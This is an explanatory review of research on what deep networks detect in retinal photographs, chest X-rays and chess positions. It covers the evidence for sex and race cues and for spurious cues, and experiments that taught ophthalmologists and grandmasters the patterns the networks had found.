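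*Predicting sex from retinal fundus photographs using automated deep learning* (Korot, Pontikos and colleagues, 2021) ran that test by training a network on UK Biobank and trying it on 252 photographs from Moorfields Eye Hospital in London. *Gender Prediction for a Multiethnic Population via Deep Learning* (Betzler, Yang and colleagues, 2021) repeated the experiment with Malay, Indian and Chinese people in Singapore. *Assessment of patient specific information in the wild on fundus photography* (Munk, Kurmann and colleagues, 2021) used a mixed group of clinic patients. *Artificial intelligence, explainability, and the scientific method* (Delavari, Ozturan and colleagues, 2023), a much smaller study, excluded all eyes with signs of disease.

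| Study | Photographs | AUC for sex |
|---|---|---|
| Poplin and colleagues | 1.8 million for training | 0.97 |
| Korot and colleagues | 173,819 for training and tuning | 0.93 |
| Betzler and colleagues | 137,511 for training | 0.87 per photograph, 0.94 per person |
| Munk and colleagues | 135,667 in all | 0.80 |
| Delavari and colleagues | 3,306 for training | 0.66 and 0.73 on two test sets |

Korot's network was right 85.4 per cent of the time on the Moorfields photographs of eyes with a healthy fovea, close to its 86.5 per cent on UK Biobank. This is good evidence that its accuracy did not depend on a quirk of one collection, although both sets came from similar cameras and some patients may have been in both. Accuracy fell to 69.4 per cent for eyes with a diseased fovea.

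The network was still right 77 per cent of the time on 714 UK Biobank photographs that specialists had rejected as too poor to grade. Korot and colleagues take this to mean that it uses subtle variations in brightness that people probably cannot distinguish. It could also have used something coarse that survives blurring, or something outside the anatomy. Dieck, Ibarra and colleagues (2020) report in *Factors in Color Fundus Photographs That Can Be Used by Humans* that some colleagues had suggested, half in jest, that the network was picking up eyelashes or traces of mascara.

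Betzler's results make it unlikely that lashes and make-up explain most of the signal. Both would affect a photograph whether or not the optic disc was in view, but on 649 photographs without the disc, the AUC was only 0.69. That is still well above chance, so the rest of the picture carries some information too.

### From heat maps to measurements

Poplin and colleagues made heat maps of the areas that influenced each prediction, and those for sex mainly highlighted the optic disc. They made the maps with smaller, weaker networks than the ones that achieved the high scores, so the maps may not show which areas the better networks relied on. A heat map also shows where a cue is without identifying it.

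Dieck and colleagues trained a network that identified sex correctly 82.9 per cent of the time, then tested several explanations for how it did so, including a genetic one. Most women have two X chromosomes, and each cell switches off one of them at random, which might arrange the light-sensitive cells in a pattern that men lack. People with Turner syndrome have a single X chromosome and therefore no such pattern. The network still classified 33 of 36 photographs of people with the syndrome as female, so the researchers rejected this explanation.

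The researchers also marked the fovea and optic disc in 15,000 photographs, but the size and position of these marks did not distinguish men from women. Covering parts of the picture with grey squares drew their attention to the blood vessels near the disc, and they found differences between men and women in the angles between certain vessels.

Delavari and colleagues turned this kind of search into a fixed procedure:

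1. They trained a network to tell male from female retinas.
2. They studied heat maps, and pictures that a program had altered to look more male or more female to the network. From these they wrote down 14 hypotheses, such as "the area around the optic disc is darker in males".
3. They measured each property in 100 new photographs.
4. They took the nine hypotheses that had done well and tested them again on 400 more photographs, correcting for the number of tests.

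Five hypotheses survived. The table gives the effect size for these five and for one that failed. The effect size is the difference between the male and female averages divided by the standard deviation.

| Property in male eyes | First 100 photographs | Next 400 photographs | Survived |
|---|---|---|---|
| More points where vessels join or end | 0.98 | 0.30 | Yes |
| More vessel branches | 1.07 | 0.27 | Yes |
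| Darker area around the optic disc | 0.35 | 0.24 | Yes |
| Greater total length of vessels | 0.79 | 0.21 | Yes |
| More vessels in the upper outer quarter | 0.61 | 0.19 | Yes |
| Larger optic disc | 0.71 | 0.12 | No |

All the effects shrank in the second test, as one would expect after choosing the best results from a small sample. The last two effects that passed did so only narrowly, with corrected p-values of 0.045 and 0.048. The 500 photographs also seem to have come from 367 patients, so some people contributed photographs of both eyes, and the statistical test treated these photographs as independent.

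Visualisations can mislead, as they did with the optic disc. When the program altered pictures to make the retina more male, the disc looked sharper and more prominent. But the researchers found no reliable difference in its brightness or the sharpness of its edge, and the difference in size did not hold up. The heat maps had highlighted the right region, since the area around the disc did differ, but the altered pictures suggested the wrong differences.

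These measurements show that male and female retinas differ, but they don't test whether the network relies on the differences (the functional role, in Freiesleben's terms). Researchers could test this by adding branches to the vessels in a photograph and checking whether the network's answer shifts towards "male".

### Teaching people to see the difference

Delavari and colleagues then tried to teach people the differences they had found. They tested 26 ophthalmologists and 31 people with no experience of retinal photographs. Participants saw 100 pairs of photographs, each with one male and one female, and were asked which was male. In about 15 minutes of training, they saw a presentation on the differences and practised on 50 pairs with feedback. They then took the test again.

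| Group | Before training | During practice | After training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ophthalmologists | 51.6% | 74.3% | 65.9% |
| Non-experts | 52.0% | 80.2% | 66.2% |

Neither group was reliably better than chance beforehand, and both improved by about 14 percentage points, so the ophthalmologists' years of experience gave them no advantage. Delavari and colleagues compare this with an experiment by Biederman and Shiffrar on telling the sex of day-old chicks, a skill that was thought to take years to learn. Beginners performed as well as professionals once they knew one simple feature to look for, because the difficulty in such cases is working out which feature matters rather than seeing it.

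An AUC is also the share of pairs ranked correctly, so we can compare these scores directly with the network's 0.66 and 0.73. Delavari and colleagues suggest that people may have learned all the patterns the network used. The scores are consistent with this but don't prove it, because two observers can be equally accurate while using different cues, as people and VGG-16 often did in the odd-one-out task.

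There is also a puzzle in the numbers. If a property is normally distributed with the same spread in both sexes and has an effect size of d, then always choosing the picture with more of it is right with probability

Φ(d / √2)

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. For the strongest survivor, with d = 0.30, this gives 58 per cent. Combining all five perfectly would give about 65 per cent if they were independent, but three of them measure much the same thing about the vessels. People should therefore have done worse than 66 per cent. The test pictures may have differed more than the 400 photographs did, or people may have learned something else from the feedback. A group that practised with feedback but without the presentation would help to show which.

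Dieck and colleagues had less success with an online quiz. They explained the angle between certain vessels, gave people 50 photographs to practise on and then tested them on 50 more. About 200 people finished the quiz. They averaged 54 per cent, and the best scored about 70 per cent. The quiz showed one photograph at a time, which is harder than choosing between two. Under the same assumptions as before, the 66 per cent that Delavari's participants scored on pairs corresponds to about 61 per cent on single photographs, so they still did better.

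### The part of the signal that nobody can name

So people can learn part of the difference, but the best networks extract far more from the photographs. Yamashita, Asaoka and colleagues (2026), in *Association between fundus sex index and hypertension, diabetes mellitus, and smoking*, worked from human knowledge instead of a network. They took 42 measurements from each of 1,653 healthy eyes, including the angles of vessels, the shape of the disc and the colours around it, and combined them in a statistical model to predict sex. They report an AUC of 0.804, compared with 0.97 for Poplin's networks. They say the features that account for the networks' success are still elusive.

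The gap is approximate, because the two groups studied different people and used very different amounts of data. Delavari's network, which learned from a few thousand photographs, had a lower AUC than the 42 measurements. Still, the missing part seems large.

The pattern could be one strong cue that everyone has overlooked, or many weak ones. If n independent cues each have effect size d, their combined effect size is d√n. An AUC of 0.97 needs a combined effect size of about 2.66, which would take roughly 80 independent cues as strong as the best of Delavari's surviving cues. A network can easily add up 80 faint differences, but people probably can't, even if each difference is visible and has a name. Malhotra and colleagues' participants failed to learn even one cue, a coloured bar in plain view.

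Dieck and colleagues write that the remaining features may be unknown "or even unconceivable to us". The evidence supports "unknown" but not "unconceivable". Nobody has isolated these features and tried to teach them to people, so no experiment has shown that people could not learn them.

Some of the signal may also reflect eye length rather than sex itself. *Relationship between fundus sex index obtained using color fundus parameters*, an earlier study of the same Japanese population, reports that men had longer eyeballs than women on average. Within each sex, people whose retinas looked more masculine by the 42 measurements also tended to have longer eyes. The correlations between eye length and the sex index, on which higher values are more feminine, were weak (−0.12 and −0.13). Eye length is a real property of the eye, not a fault in the photograph, but a network that relied on it would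 be using a stand-in for sex and would tend to misclassify women with long eyes.

### Eyeliner, exposure and race

Lang, Yaya-Stupp and colleagues (2023), in *Using generative AI to investigate medical imagery models and datasets*, came closer to testing what a classifier relies on. They trained a second network to redraw medical images without changing the classifier's answers. This let them change one visual attribute at a time and record how the classifier's score changed. A panel of doctors, engineers and social scientists discussed what each attribute was and why it might be predictive.

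Making the blood vessels behind the retina more visible raised the score for "male", although earlier research had suggested the opposite. The panel thought the men and women in this collection might have differed in short-sightedness or eye pigment, which would make the cue unreliable elsewhere.

For other predictions, some attributes had little or nothing to do with the condition itself.

| Prediction | Change that raised the score | The panel's suggestion |
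|---|---|---|
| Low haemoglobin, from photographs of the outside of the eye | Thicker, denser eyeliner | Low haemoglobin is common in women of reproductive age, and make-up is a sign of sex |
| Poor control of blood sugar, from the same photographs | A thinner pale ring around the cornea | The ring is a sign of age, and the screening programme had referred its sickest patients elsewhere, so the older ones who remained were fairly healthy |
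| Abnormal chest X-ray | A darker image | Hospitals often use portable machines for sicker patients, and their exposure varies more |

The eyeliner makes the joke about mascara less absurd, although lashes normally appear in photographs of the outside of the eye and not in photographs of the retina. Anyone can see all three cues, but experts had not used them because they are poor evidence of illness. A network that relies on them could fail at a hospital with different patients or machines. The darkness of an X-ray comes partly from the instrument, so it fits Buckner's category of artefacts. The eyeliner is really there, so it is better described as a spurious cue.

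The most disputed case is race. *Reading Race* (2021) reports that networks can easily predict patients' self-reported race from X-rays and other medical images, although clinical experts cannot easily do so and know of no reliable sign to look for. The finding held for several types of image, many collections and various clinical tasks, so a quirk of any one hospital is an unlikely explanation. Habits that many hospitals share, such as which patients they X-ray in bed, might still explain it.

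Lang and colleagues trained a similar network on chest X-rays and examined three attributes that affected its score for "Black":

- **More conspicuous bones raised the score.** Denser bones would look like this, and some studies report differences in bone density between racial groups. The panel declined to call the difference biological, because environment and other factors that nobody had recorded could also produce it.
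- **Larger upper lungs lowered the score.** This can be a sign of chronic lung disease. Some studies find the disease less often in Black patients, but others find that doctors screen them for it less often. The panel classed the attribute as a likely confounder, meaning an outside factor linked to both the image and the label.
- **A higher collarbone lowered the score.** The collarbone appears higher on X-rays taken at the bedside. Black patients in the United States go into hospital more often, so the panel had expected the opposite. White patients may have been overrepresented among the bedside X-rays in this collection.

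None of these explanations is established, and Lang and colleagues stress that their method does not identify causes. They also did not show that the three attributes account for most of the network's accuracy. They propose training separate networks for bedside and standard X-rays to deal with the difference in exposure. Doing this for networks that predict race would show how much of the prediction depends on how staff took the X-ray.

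Race also differs from sex in that the label records a social category rather than an anatomical trait. Any cue in the X-ray can therefore only be a correlate, whether it comes from ancestry, living conditions or hospital practice. A network may predict the label very well by finding several different correlates of how people live and receive treatment, without finding a property that people had overlooked.

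Researchers can rule out some of these explanations in advance by matching the groups they compare. *Specialized AI could elevate diabetes related blindness risk prevention* (2026), from the Vancouver Coastal Health Research Institute, describes a follow-up to the retinal studies. The researchers trained a network to identify sex from 2,967 retinal photographs of people with diabetic eye disease. They chose men and women who were similar in age, ethnicity, blood sugar and severity of disease, so the network could not infer sex from any of these. Researchers can only match groups on factors they have thought of and recorded.

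Lang and colleagues also found changes in the redrawn images that affected the classifier's score and that experts could see but not describe or explain. People might learn to recognise such patterns from examples alone, much as they learn faces.

### Human concepts in a self-taught chess program

Chess avoids some of these difficulties. A chess program receives the exact position of every piece, so the data contains no traces of a particular camera or hospital. AlphaZero also learned by playing against itself, with no human examples to imitate.

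In *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero*, McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2021) trained probes to read human chess concepts from the program's activations, and could read many of them with good accuracy. Many of the concepts became readable during training around the time the program's knowledge of openings developed rapidly.

A probe might partly recover any concept defined by the arrangement of the chess pieces even from an untrained network, because the board position already contains the information. If the concept becomes easier to recover during training, then training has contributed something.

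The chess result is better evidence for shared concepts than most of the results on photographs, where people had supplied the labels or captions, because researchers found human ideas in the features of a program that had no access to human games. But the researchers chose which ideas to look for, and the program may not use them. The program and human players also share the rules and the goal of winning, which may make agreement more likely in chess than in recognising animals. AI Impacts' *Do neural networks learn human concepts?* cites the chess result but leaves open how far networks learn concepts that humans can understand.

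### New chess concepts for grandmasters

AlphaZero plays chess better than any person, so it may also have ideas that people lack. *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (Schut, Tomašev and colleagues, 2023) describes a method for extracting new concepts from AlphaZero and choosing positions that illustrate each one. Four top grandmasters studied such positions and became better at solving them. Schut and colleagues conclude that AlphaZero may have knowledge that is new to people but that they can understand.

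The result fits the one on retinas, where experts also learned something from a network that they had not found themselves. But a trial with four people supports only a modest conclusion. If studying the positions had no effect and each grandmaster was equally likely to do better or worse the second time, all four would improve in one trial out of 16. They might also have improved by getting used to the type of puzzle. A comparison group that studied equally difficult positions unrelated to the concepts would separate this effect from that of learning the concepts.

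Although chess involves no cameras, a program that trains against itself could still learn patterns that work mainly against opponents who play as it does. Grandmasters could check whether a pattern is more generally useful by trying it against other people and other programs.

A grandmaster might also solve the positions without grasping the concept, just by learning that the surprising move is usually the right one in these puzzles. To check for this, researchers could include similar-looking positions where the surprising move is wrong and see whether the grandmaster still plays it.

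An idea that began in AlphaZero would become a human concept in Freiesleben's sense once a grandmaster could use it and explain it. The improved scores bear on whether the grandmasters can use it. To test whether they can explain it, the researchers could have one of the four grandmasters teach the idea to a player who has never seen AlphaZero's examples, then test that player on new positions.
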